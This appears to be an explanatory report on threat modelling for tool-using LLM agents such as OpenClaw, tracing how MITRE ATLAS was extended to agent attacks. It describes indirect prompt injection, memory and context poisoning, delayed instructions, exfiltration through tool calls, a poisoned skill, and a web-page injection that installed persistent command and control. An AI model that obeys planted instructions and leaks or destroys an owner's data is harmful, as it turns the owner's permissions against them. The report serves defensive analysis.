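# Threat modelling for LLM agents that take external messages and call tools

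## Agents that read messages, call tools and install skills, and how threats to them are modelled

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a request to run a function such as a shell command, a web fetch or an outgoing message. Some agents take instructions through messaging channels, which are outside services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or email. They also gain new abilities from skills, installable packages of written instructions that often include code. The owner of such an agent can text it to move files on a home computer, so text from outside can cause commands to run on that computer.

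One such agent, OpenClaw, is the subject of several published threat models. It is open-source, was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and can run on its user's own computer. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, date its public release to November 2025 and count more than 330,000 stars for it on GitHub.

A threat model is a structured account of what a system does, who could harm it, how they could do so, and what protections are in place. People who write one for an AI system often label each threat with an entry from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS began with attacks on machine-learning models, so it is unclear how well its labels fit programs that read a stranger's message and then run a command, and which threats to those programs have no label.

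### One harmless request

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent sends it a Telegram message with a link to a conference's web page and asks when registration closes. Nobody involved intends any harm. Wang and colleagues divide the agent into seven components, and the message will pass through most of them. The components are the user interface, gateway, runtime, reasoning engine (the language model), skill system, memory system and execution nodes, where the agent interacts with files, terminals and browsers.

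The message arrives first at the gateway, the component that authenticates senders and routes messages between channels and the agent. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as a single long-lived process that holds all the messaging connections on a host. Under the default policy in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, a stranger receives a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the stranger's messages until the owner approves the code, which expires after an hour. The owner can also set a list of permitted senders or open the agent to anybody. Here the owner sent the message, so the gateway lets it through. So far the model has received no text, and the only permission checked is the sender's right to start the agent.

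The right to start the agent does not determine whose text the model receives. If the owner had replied to someone else's message in a group chat, the quoted text would have been included with the reply. By default, OpenClaw passes quotations, thread history and forwarding details to the model unfiltered, including text from people who are not allowed to start the agent.

Next the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see for this turn. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* stresses that the model has no access to the owner's history or to its own list of abilities unless the runtime includes them. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes what the context contains. OpenClaw's developers supply fixed sections on topics such as tools and safety. Files from the agent's working folder follow,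 including notes on the agent's persona and its user, and MEMORY.md, a long-term summary that carries over between conversations. By default, the runtime cuts each file at 12,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000. The model gets only a name, a description and a file path for each skill, and it opens the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. According to OpenClaw's packaged documentation, the context also includes conversation history, attachments and the results of earlier tool calls.

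An OpenClaw agent's context includes text written by OpenClaw's developers, the owner, whoever wrote the skills, and the agent itself in earlier sessions. It may also include text from other people. All direct messages to the agent share one session by default, so when two people have permission to write to it, one person's messages are in the context when the model answers the other.

The runtime sends this package to the model, which returns either a reply or a tool call. Here it returns a call to fetch the conference page. The model has no permissions itself; the runtime acts on the model's text with whatever access the owner has given the agent. A web fetch uses the network connection, while a shell command would use the computer itself. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands run on the host without an approval prompt by default, and everyone who can message a tool-enabled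 agent shares its authority over tools. Some skills also need passwords or access keys for online services. OpenClaw's *Skills* explains that the runtime loads these into the host process for the length of the turn, and warns that third-party skills should be treated as untrusted code.

The text of the returned page goes into the context beside the rest, although its author never went through pairing. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how the runtime puts markers around such text to label it as external and untrusted. The model finds the date and writes a reply, the gateway delivers it over Telegram, and the runtime saves the transcript, including tool results. When the owner next writes, the text of the conference page may still be in the context. The reply could also have gone to someone other than the owner because, as OpenClaw's *Security* points out, an agent with access to the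 message tool can by default write to other conversations and on other channels.

### Instructions and data in one channel

The model received all the text in that request as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers use tags in the sequence to give each passage a role, such as system, user or tool. The roles are ranked: the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. The model has to learn this ranking in training, but Ye and colleagues found that it learns to judge roles by how the text sounds. They trained classifiers to recognise the tags from a model's internal activity, using identical text under every tag so that the classifiers could not rely on style. They then ran the classifiers on a short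 conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation carried the user's tag.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion of data with instructions through earlier security problems, including buffer overflows, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input is added, so the database cannot mistake the input for part of the command. This works because SQL, unlike English, has a formal grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may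 be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that even comparing the two is dangerous. A language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice, but not a hard boundary.

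The single channel is a design choice, however. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with two small models, of four and seven billion parameters. Each was trained in two versions, one with the usual single stream and one with separate streams for the system prompt, the user's input and the model's response. The separate streams lowered the success rate of injection attacks on nearly every benchmark, without any training against attacks. But these models are much smaller than the ones people connect to their email, and the separate streams made successful attacks less frequent without ruling them out.

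Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker sends it to the model, and indirect if it arrives in content that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never notice. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that the user can be an innocent victim of indirect injection.

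For the Telegram request, a direct attacker would have to get past the gateway's sender check. According to OpenClaw's *Security and access control*, the pairing default stops a stranger's direct message from reaching the model. An indirect attacker only needs edit access to the conference page. The distinction is less clear when an owner pastes a stranger's text into the chat. Narisetty and colleagues classify injections by where they arrive, which makes pasted text direct, although it would be indirect if classified by who wrote it. They treat the user's own input as trustworthy but acknowledge that this can be wrong.

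A program is called a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its privileges on their behalf. The author of the conference page has no account on the owner's computer, but the agent does. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies and concludes that an injection can do as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly.

### Building a threat model

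Threat modelling starts by identifying assets, the things worth protecting. Narisetty and colleagues name two for tool-using agents: the integrity of consequential actions, such as file writes, outgoing messages and payments, and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach. The next step is to describe what attackers control and know. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the agent's design, including its defences, and can keep adjusting the attack, but cannot tamper with the language model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. Writing these assumptions down helps because people who disagree about whether a defence works have often assumed different attackers.

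The analyst also draws the data flows, which for an agent look much like the path of the Telegram request, and marks the trust boundaries on them. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The request crossed one between Telegram and the gateway, another when the web page's text entered the context, and another when the model's output became an action on the computer. Installing a skill from a public registry would have added one more. (OpenClaw's developers draw theirs more coarsely, around a whole gateway and everyone who may use it.)

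Inputs are hard to label as trusted or untrusted when their categories overlap. Narisetty and colleagues rank the system prompt as trustworthy and the agent's stored memory as untrusted, but OpenClaw's runtime puts its memory file, MEMORY.md, inside the system prompt. A sentence in that file is therefore trusted or untrusted depending on which label an analyst applies, and neither label appears in the model's input.

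The analyst then estimates each threat's likelihood and impact and combines them into a rating. Protections can reduce either one. A model that better resists injection makes a successful attack less likely. A warning in the prompt may do the same, but OpenClaw's developers call the safety text in their own system prompt advisory and rely on tool policies, approval prompts, sandboxes (isolated environments for running commands) and sender lists for enforcement. Keeping powerful tools away from an agent that reads strangers' email reduces the damage an injection can do, but not its likelihood.

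Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting such protections. David C expects prompt injection always to leave some, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate it. OpenClaw's developers similarly advise owners to assume that the model can be manipulated, and to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act.

### ATLAS and ATT&CK

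A threat catalogue helps an analyst find threats they would not have thought of. Two catalogues from MITRE are relevant here. ATT&CK, the older one, covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS follows its pattern for AI systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as persistence. A technique is a catalogued way of reaching that goal, with its own identifier and sometimes sub-techniques. Mitigations are measures against particular techniques. Case studies describe a real attack, or an exercise by researchers, as a sequence of steps, each with its tactic and technique.

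The 2026.07 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics. Fourteen link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, including reconnaissance, initial access, execution, exfiltration and impact. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers gaining access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on one, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on. Two of the fourteen, Credential Access and Privilege Escalation, are defined without mentioning AI. The definitions of the others refer to AI systems or artifacts, which reflects the catalogue's origins. ATLAS defines Persistence as keeping a foothold "via AI artifacts or software", and MITRE gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples. In an agent like the one on Telegram, a line planted in a memory file could keep a foothold without any training.

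Techniques have a maturity grade based on the evidence behind them: feasible, demonstrated or realized, which means that attackers have used the technique in real attacks. Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000), in which an attacker researches how a victim uses AI, has the grade demonstrated and a link to ATT&CK technique T1596. Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) has the grade realized. Another field records the kinds of system a technique applies to, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI.

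### What a mapping is good for

A mapping matches each threat, or each step of an attack, to a catalogue entry. For example, a web page might plant a note in an agent's memory that later causes a private file to leave the machine. An analyst would put the note under Persistence and the leak under Exfiltration, and an analyst at another company who has never seen OpenClaw could compare both with entries from a different product. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS for this reason, having found that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A mapping also helps analysts check coverage. If a threat model has nothing under Credential Access, either the agent holds no credentials or the analyst overlooked them. Because the catalogue links mitigations to techniques, a mapping also gives analysts a list of defences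 to consider for each threat.

The grade "realized" means that attackers have used a technique somewhere, but it does not give a probability. Experiments and incident data are needed to estimate how often attackers use the technique and whether it would work on this agent with these settings.

Some of the best evidence on what a mapping leaves out comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), in which Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied attackers who used the company's model, Claude, mostly to break into other people's computers. In an attack on an agent, by contrast, the AI belongs to the victim and the attacker turns it against its owner. One incident can involve both, because an attacker can use one model to attack another, but a count of criminals who use Claude is weak evidence of how safe an OpenClaw agent is. The study's experience of mapping is still relevant to agents.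 Guru and colleagues took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and mapped their activity to ATT&CK. They matched all 13,873 observations to the framework, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly (0.27) with the risk score that Guru and colleagues had devised, which is the company's own construction. The account with the highest possible score belonged to an espionage group that used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. The group differed in using an AI agent that chained the stages of the attack together with little human direction. ATT&CK had no identifier for that, even though every observation had a label. The labels covered every observation partly because the researchers had picked accounts with enough detail to map.

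A full set of labels cannot prove that a list of threats is complete, because MITRE can catalogue only threats that somebody has reported or thought of, and only those that fit the catalogue's structure. The definition of each of the sixteen tactics in ATLAS begins with "The adversary is", so no tactic covers an agent that deletes its owner's files through a misunderstanding.

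## 2020 to January 2026: a catalogue of attacks on models is extended to agents

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of known attacks on machine-learning (ML) systems that Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with help from eleven other organisations. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), reports that 25 of 28 businesses surveyed said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Security analysts tended to see attacks on ML as a problem for the future. To reach these analysts, Microsoft and MITRE laid the matrix out like ATT&CK, which the analysts already used.

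The contributors also limited the matrix to attacks that had worked. In an interview MITRE published about the project, Mikel Rodriguez, who ran its AI centre, argued that people who try to imagine every possible threat make no progress and should work from real ones. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a draft guide from that September, warned that the matrix listed only known attacks and gave no way to rank them by risk.

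### What the catalogue protected

In ATT&CK, persistence means persistence in a company's network. Under the draft guide, readers of the new matrix were to take it as persistence in the "ML subsystem" and to read the other tactics the same way. The contributors coloured techniques specific to machine learning orange and left those borrowed from ATT&CK white. Some attacks used only borrowed techniques. In one of the first case studies, a security researcher registered as a new user of Clearview AI's misconfigured code repository and, without having to fool a model, found credentials, keys to cloud storage and copies of the company's applications.

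ATLAS opened in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE had taken 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, and later wrote its own definitions for them. According to the dates in the July 2026 edition, MITRE created ten of these definitions in January 2022 and last edited them in April 2025, before ATLAS had any techniques specific to agents.

The definitions show what MITRE was protecting. Execution means running malicious code "embedded in AI artifacts or software". Exfiltration means stealing "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system", and MITRE counts models, datasets and the records a model produces in use as AI artifacts. Under Collection, attackers look for things worth stealing in places that include model repositories and container registries, where companies store packaged software. Defense Evasion means avoiding detection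 by "AI-enabled security software", so that definition treats AI as part of the defence.

An attacker can get the agent on Telegram to send out its owner's tax return without running malicious code or taking an AI artifact. An analyst could still file the theft under Exfiltration, because MITRE's longer explanation of that tactic covers data stolen from a network in general. But an analyst who read only the definition would have no reason to think of a tax return.

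### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Three kinds of attack on models dominated the early catalogue. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. The draft guide's example is an attack on the security company Proofpoint's email filter. Researchers collected the scores the filter left in email headers, used them to build an imitation of the filter, and studied it to learn what the real filter would let through. They then wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

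In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data. MITRE's example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that used its conversations as training data. A group of users coordinated to feed it offensive material, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

Model extraction means copying a private model by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers. The thief can then use the copy without paying for each query. Microsoft found that extraction is rarely the end of an attack and usually leads to evasion, as it did with the Proofpoint filter. The draft guide also listed a related case that involved no queries. While OpenAI was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2, two researchers rebuilt it from public documentation. The guide's contributors treated this as an attack because they regarded the model as the thing to protect.

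None of the three describes an agent that misuses a legitimate tool. Suppose the conference page in the Telegram example had contained an instruction to email the owner's files to a stranger, and the agent had obeyed. The model's weights would be unchanged, so nobody would have poisoned its training. Nobody would have copied the model either, and the email tool would have worked as intended.

Evasion is the closest match, since the attacker also supplies an input to a finished model. The draft guide's definition, changing a query to get the desired response, was loose enough to include prompt injection. But evasion does damage through a wrong answer that somebody else relies on, as when a filter passes a bad email and an employee opens it. An agent's output can itself be an action, taken with the owner's permissions. An analyst who wrote "evasion" beside the stolen files would not have recorded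 which tool was involved, what permissions it ran with or where the files went. MITRE now lists its evasion technique as applying only to predictive AI, such as classifiers.

The draft guide had one more candidate, "reprogramming", which meant making a system do something it was not programmed to do. It did not fit, because the agent was programmed to send email. An analyst in 2021 could have used Exfiltration via Cyber Means, an ATLAS technique that refers the reader to ATT&CK for details. That label would have recorded the loss of the files, but not that a sentence on a web page had caused it.

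### Language models and their plugins

The first ATLAS techniques written for large language models (LLMs) were created on 25 October 2023, as were ATLAS's own Privilege Escalation and Credential Access tactics. MITRE (2023) announced the techniques with Microsoft on 6 November. They included prompt injection, with direct and indirect sub-techniques, jailbreaks, which get a model to drop its safety restrictions, and leaks of private data through a model's answers.

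The announcement was based on three case studies from that year. PoisonGPT followed the older pattern of attacking the model itself. Researchers altered a language model so that it stated false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public site for sharing models. In the other two, the model was a way to reach something else. A malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session and extract the conversation history through plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services. An attacker could also make MathGPT, a site that used GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions, reveal its owner's GPT-3 access key, which could have been used to run up charges on the owner's account.

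MITRE's entry for this kind of threat was LLM Plugin Compromise. An older copy of the catalogue, *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, preserves the original text. The first sentence describes an attacker who uses access to a language model "to compromise connected plugins". The rest describes calling other applications, retrieving sensitive data and running commands, all of which the attacker could do through plugins that worked as intended.

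MITRE renamed the entry *AI Agent Tool Invocation* in September 2025. In the revised text, the attacker uses access to an agent "to invoke tools the agent has access to", so the tools no longer need to be compromised. MITRE also added that an agent may have tools its users cannot reach directly. An attacker who controls the agent gains those tools too, which is the confused-deputy problem in the catalogue's own vocabulary. The identifier, AML.T0053, stayed the same, so old mappings that cite it still lead to the right page, but whoever wrote them may have had a compromised plugin in mind.

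Other additions before the autumn of 2025 mostly concerned chatbots that look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's context. In March 2025 MITRE created an entry called RAG Poisoning, for malicious content planted in such a collection. In April it created another, LLM Response Rendering, for replies that make the user's own application send private data to an attacker when it displays them. Even a system without tools can leak data in this way.

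Drive-by Compromise, also from April 2025, is more relevant to the Telegram example. It covers a prompt injection that reaches an agent through a web page the agent fetches for its user. An analyst could now label the arrival of a malicious instruction from the conference page, but MITRE had not yet published labels for most of what the agent might do next.

### The September 2025 release

Version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data came out in September 2025. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Since the launch, the number of techniques had more than doubled, but there was one fewer tactic. Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised system to others, was missing. MITRE had imported it from ATT&CK in 2021 but had not yet written a version for AI.

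The release added the maturity field, which grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. A technique is feasible if it has worked in research or an academic setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a mock attack by security staff) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and realized if it has been used in a real attack. MITRE had earlier described ATLAS as drawing on academic research, red-team demonstrations and real-world observations, and the grades formalised that distinction.

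The website later gained a filter for the grades. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents it as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats, which the contributors to the 2020 matrix were unwilling to offer. The grades are a weak basis for setting priorities, because a new technique may lack a real incident only because the systems it works on are new. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE still grades indirect prompt injection as demonstrated and direct injection as realized, but this difference doesn't show that indirect injection is less of a threat to the owner of an email-reading agent.

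The same release added the first seven techniques and seven sub-techniques written for agents, which MITRE developed with Zenity. MITRE adapted entries from an open-source list of attacks on AI agents that Zenity had already published. Zenity sells security products for these agents, so it has an interest in a long list of threats. A grade of "demonstrated" does not remove this concern, because MITRE's definition does not require the demonstration to be independent.

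MITRE dates all fourteen to 30 September 2025. The September release notes list a fifteenth new entry, for prompt injections triggered by a user's action or a system event, but MITRE's data file dates that one to 4 November. Either MITRE added the entry to the notes later or the date in the file is not the original. Creation dates in ATLAS are therefore a good guide to the order of events, but not proof of what the catalogue contained on a given day.

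### Poisoned context and changed settings

Context poisoning is the entry least like an attack on a model, because the attacker changes the model's context and leaves the model itself unchanged. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines it as manipulating the context that an agent's language model uses in order to change the agent's behaviour persistently.

One sub-technique targets the agent's memory. People normally add to it in conversation, by asking the agent to remember a preference. An attacker can make the same kind of request through a direct or indirect injection, and the agent may act on the resulting memory weeks later, when the web page or email that contained the injection is gone.

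The other sub-technique concerns the thread, the conversation that the model receives again at every turn. A malicious message there can affect everything that follows in the same thread. MITRE observes that such a message can remain in the model's input for longer as models accept longer contexts. It gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel with several participants, where one person's malicious message can change how the agent later treats the others.

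That example is close to how people use OpenClaw, and the gateway's sender check does not address the threat it describes. The malicious message may come from a legitimate member of the channel. Even if the agent ignores everyone except its owner, another member's message can enter the context through a quotation or the thread history when the owner next sends a message. MITRE created the entry about two months before OpenClaw's public release, though it has edited the text since.

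An attacker can also change the agent's settings. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources and settings of connected tools. Such a change persists across sessions and affects every agent that shares the configuration. It can also switch off protections that the runtime enforces whatever the model decides, such as a rule that a person must approve risky actions. In this respect it is more serious than a planted memory, which can only influence the model.

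The two techniques overlap in OpenClaw because MEMORY.md is part of the system prompt. Under MITRE's definitions, an analyst who finds a malicious line in that file could label it as either memory poisoning or a modification of the system prompt. Two threat models of OpenClaw may therefore use different labels for the same threat.

### Credentials, discovery and exfiltration

Agents need passwords and access keys to use outside services, and people often leave these in the agent's configuration files for convenience. MITRE's entry "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration" covers an attacker who reads them there. The attacker can then log in to the email account or database directly, without using the agent. Restoring the agent to a clean state would not invalidate the stolen credentials.

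RAG Credential Harvesting, another of the fourteen, covers passwords in internal documents that a search system has indexed. The agent can retrieve them like any other text. Whoever set up the agent may not know the passwords are there, and would not find them by checking the agent's configuration.

Before using an agent, an attacker may want to know what it can do. The technique Discover AI Agent Configuration includes reading the agent's files or dashboard and asking the agent about its tools. Its sub-techniques cover the data the agent can consult, the tools it can call, and the events that start it running, such as an incoming email or message. Knowledge of these events matters for agents that act without a person present, because an attacker who knows that every email to a certain address starts the agent can start it from outside. OpenClaw's code and default settings are public, so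 an attacker already has much of this information and needs discovery mainly to learn what a particular owner has changed or connected.

Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is the entry that describes the stolen tax return. In Zenity's summary of the original version, an attacker uses prompts to make an agent call a tool that can write or send data, with the sensitive information in the tool's inputs. The tool might send an email, edit a document or update a customer record. MITRE notes that the data then leaves as part of a seemingly legitimate action. Security software that looks for malicious programs or unusual connections would find neither, because the agent would be using its normal email service. An attacker could use OpenClaw's message tool for this, given its default reach.

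The release also added a technique for collecting data through an organisation's AI services, either from a RAG database or through an agent's tools. It is separate from the exfiltration entry, which covers getting the data out. An attack may collect and exfiltrate data in one turn, but the defences differ because limiting what an agent can read does not limit where it can send data.

### October 2025 to January 2026

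MITRE created its own version of Lateral Movement on 27 October 2025, which brought the number of tactics back to sixteen. The tactic appears in version 5.1.0 of the data for MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*. Most of the definition concerns systems that AI developers use, such as model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines. It ends with the remark that agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. In the July 2026 edition, this is still the only one of the sixteen tactic definitions that mentions agents. MITRE had added techniques for agents under tactics it had defined for models.

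Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, created two days later, covers malicious text that enters an organisation through any application that accepts outside input. MITRE's examples are email, shared documents and service desk ticketing systems. The text may sit for a long time before an agent reads it, and it may reach several users and AI tools. In OpenClaw such text bypasses pairing, since a stranger's email reaches the model as soon as the owner asks for a summary of the inbox. Version 5.1.0 also includes a matching form of reconnaissance under the older technique Active Scanning, in which an attacker can write to an organisation's service addresses and judge from the replies whether an agent is managing the inbox.

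Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, from 4 November, can get around a defence used by some agents, which refuse to use certain tools during any turn in which the context contains untrusted content. The injected instruction tells the model to wait for a later event, such as the user's next message. The defence works only if untrusted text can do no harm after the turn in which it arrives. In the Telegram example, a block limited to the first turn could have expired while the conference page's text was still in the context.

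Four more agent techniques are dated 25 November 2025. Zenity lists them among its contributions to the first ATLAS update of 2026, so anyone who mapped an agent to the published catalogue in December 2025 could not have used them.

- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting covers passwords and keys that an attacker collects through an agent's tools, from places such as shared drives, code repositories, Slack or a note-taking application. The agent's own configuration may contain no secrets at all.
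- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning covers malicious or false content in a data source that an agent consults through a tool. The tool itself is sound.
- AI Agent Clickbait covers web pages designed to make an agent that operates a browser click, copy or navigate where its user did not intend.
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers an attacker who deletes files or other data through an agent's tools.

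Tool data poisoning is the hardest technique to distinguish from similar ones. In a July 2026 revision, MITRE separated it from them by who controls the source. A malicious instruction in a company's own database is tool data poisoning. If it arrived through a public form, it may also be prompt infiltration, and if it is on a website the attacker runs, it may instead be a drive-by compromise. The model could receive the same sentence in all three cases, so the distinction is of little use for making the model resist injection, but it helps an owner decide which sources an agent may read. MITRE's entry also covers false content that contains no instruction, such as a wrong figure in a database, which a filter for prompt injections would not detect.

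Zenity's list for the same update includes the technique AI Service API, which MITRE created on 24 December 2025 after the SesameOp case. In that case, attackers hid their commands to a compromised computer in ordinary traffic to OpenAI's Assistants service. On 28 January 2026 MITRE created Deploy AI Agent, which covers attackers who start their own agent inside the victim's systems. MITRE remarks that attackers also lose some control by doing this, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. Neither technique requires the victim to own an agent. The entries MITRE created two days later relate to its study of attacks on OpenClaw.

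The gap between creation and release has since shortened. MITRE's release notes list no update between October 2024 and March 2025, but Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. They also say that Secure AI, a project MITRE began in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies by April 2026.

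The main agent techniques that MITRE had created by 28 January 2026 are below, with their grades in the July 2026 edition.

| Technique | Identifier | Created | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Tool Invocation (formerly LLM Plugin Compromise) | AML.T0053 | 25 October 2023 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | AML.T0080 | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0081 | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated |
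| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0083 | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0084 | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | 30 September 2025 | Realized |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 | 29 October 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | AML.T0094 | 4 November 2025 | Demonstrated |
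| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | AML.T0098 | 25 November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | AML.T0099 | 25 November 2025 | Feasible |
| AI Agent Clickbait | AML.T0100 | 25 November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0101 | 25 November 2025 | Realized |
| Deploy AI Agent | AML.T0103 | 28 January 2026 | Realized |

MITRE's grades are not fully consistent. It grades the destruction of data through an agent's tools as realized, but the general technique of invoking those tools only as demonstrated, even though an attacker must invoke the tools to destroy data through them. An analyst who filtered the catalogue for realized techniques would keep the two specific entries, on destruction and exfiltration, but lose the general one. For an agent like OpenClaw, this would remove the label for most of what an attacker could do with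 it, including running a shell command or sending a message in the owner's name.

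## January and February 2026: MITRE maps four attacks on OpenClaw

In a report dated 9 February, MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on OpenClaw that security researchers had carried out over the previous fifteen days. MITRE mapped each attack to ATLAS, drew all four as one graph and listed protections against them. Cunningham and Dotter later described the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, apparently this one, as a quicker way to analyse new incidents.

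MITRE sorts ATLAS case studies into incidents and exercises. It filed all four attacks as exercises because researchers ran them to demonstrate a weakness, but two still reached live installations or members of the public.

### Two experiments by Jamieson O'Reilly

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who founded the company Dvuln, carried out the first two attacks. On 25 January he reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces, the web pages where owners manage their agents, were open to anyone on the internet. Some had no login, and on others a misconfigured proxy (a server that relays traffic) let him bypass the login. He could then read the agents' configuration, which held access keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram and Slack credentials, and links for attaching a device to a Signal account. He could also chat with the agents and have them run commands. At least one ran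 them as root, the administrator account with full privileges, although only inside a container (an isolated environment on the host).

The pairing rule did not protect these owners, because O'Reilly got in through their control pages rather than a messaging channel.

MITRE breaks this case (AML.CS0048) into ten steps, but O'Reilly carried out only the first seven. In the last three, he could have used the stolen credentials to tamper with chat histories, copy private conversations and send messages in the owner's name. MITRE says so in the description of each step, but an analyst who counted only the labels would assume he had carried out all ten.

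A day later O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw's skill registry, then named ClawdHub. The skill contained a hidden instruction that made the agent run a command on the user's machine (AML.CS0049). The command contacted O'Reilly's server but did no damage. Users saw a message telling them they had been harmlessly hacked, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

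According to MITRE's report, this skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour. O'Reilly told another news site, The Stack, that he had produced that number himself. The registry neither limited repeat downloads nor checked who made them, so he used a script to request the skill repeatedly and make it look popular. The report mentions that he exploited the registry to create false trust, but a reader could easily mistake the 4,000 downloads for 4,000 victims. MITRE's own case study gives a better count of the people affected, reporting that 16 different users downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours.

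MITRE names OpenClaw as the target in this case study, but the steps it describes on the user's machine took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The case is therefore good evidence about the registry, which gave users a false signal of trust and did not show them every file in a skill. It is weaker evidence about how OpenClaw itself handles a malicious skill.

### A link and a web page

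The security company DepthFirst demonstrated the third attack (AML.CS0050) on 1 February. It relied on a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253. If an OpenClaw user clicked a malicious link, a script in the browser could steal the token that controls the gateway, use it to turn off the agent's approval prompts and sandbox, and then run commands directly on the host. According to MITRE, the whole attack takes milliseconds after the click.

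The language model plays no part in this attack, so better resistance to prompt injection would not prevent it. The attack uses a familiar kind of web security flaw, made worse by what the gateway can do. The sandbox would also have protected some owners less than MITRE's account suggests, because it was off by default, according to a list by the engineer Daniel Miessler reported in The Stack.

The fourth attack, which HiddenLayer demonstrated on 3 February (AML.CS0051), is the closest to the Telegram example. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an indirect prompt injection. HiddenLayer's researchers had disguised parts of the text as a message from the user and as the model's own reasoning, which is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The agent ran a script from the researchers' server, and the script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes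 in its system prompt. In later conversations the agent fetched new instructions from the same server, so an attacker could keep directing the compromised machine, a technique known as command and control.

The tactics below come from the July 2026 edition of ATLAS. MITRE has edited the second and fourth case studies since February, and some of their labels did not exist when the report came out.

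| Case | Who and when | Tactics for steps carried out | Tactics for steps only described as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interfaces (AML.CS0048) | O'Reilly, 25 January | Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Credential Access, Execution, Discovery, Privilege Escalation | Defense Evasion, Exfiltration, Impact |
| Poisoned skill (AML.CS0049) | O'Reilly, 26 January | Resource Development, Defense Evasion, Initial Access, Persistence, Execution, Privilege Escalation | Impact |
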